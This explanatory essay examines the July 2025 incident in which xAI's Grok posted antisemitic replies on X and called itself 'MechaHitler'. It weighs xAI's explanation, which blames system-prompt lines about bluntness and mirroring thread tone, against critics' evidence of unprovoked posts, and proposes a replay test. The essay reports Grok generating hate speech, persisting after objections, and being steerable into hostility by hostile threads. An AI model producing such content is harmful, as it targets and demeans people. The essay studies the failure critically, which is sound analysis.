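The best-known case of a deployed chatbot apparently following users' prompts to produce hateful text involved Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. When users of the social network X tag Grok in a thread, it replies publicly. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text. Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please.

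On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed the bot's behaviour on a change to the code that supplied its instructions, not on the underlying language model. The change had been active for about 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions. xAI said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, and it named three. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

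According to xAI, the instruction to follow tone and context made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or declined to respond. The company said it had removed the old code and redesigned the system, and would publish Grok's new system prompt.

If this account is right, the incident is a clear example of the conflict. Preference training normally makes a reply's tone depend less on the message's tone. An instruction to reflect the user's tone would restore that dependence, and any user on a public network could then get hostile replies by writing hostile messages.

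Critics disputed the account that Grok was merely matching the thread. The historian Angus Johnston called it easily falsified, because in one of the most widely shared examples nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did. Grok also persisted after several users objected, when matching the thread should have made it more civil.

Another possible cause was a line that xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt a few days before the incident, instructing it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The company removed the line on the day of the hateful posts. Instructions can produce unprovoked content. In May 2025, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

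Grok's unprovoked replies show that following users' posts cannot explain everything it wrote that day. The instruction about tone may still have done harm. xAI named three instructions, and the one about giving offence could have produced hateful text in civil threads while the one about tone made hostile threads worse.

xAI's experiments could have settled how much each instruction mattered, but the company did not publish their results. Outsiders do not know how many threads it tested, how often Grok's replies were hateful with and without each line, or whether the lines had an effect only in combination. xAI also had an interest in an explanation that cleared its model and put part of the blame on what users had posted. Its account is good evidence that the instructions were in place, since the company had little reason to invent them, and weaker evidence about what they caused.

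A convincing test would replay the original threads with each instruction removed in turn, and separate threads that already contained hateful posts from those that did not. If the instruction about tone was the main cause, removing it should eliminate most of the hateful replies in the first group and change little in the second. If hateful replies remained common in both groups, the cause would be the other instructions or the model itself.
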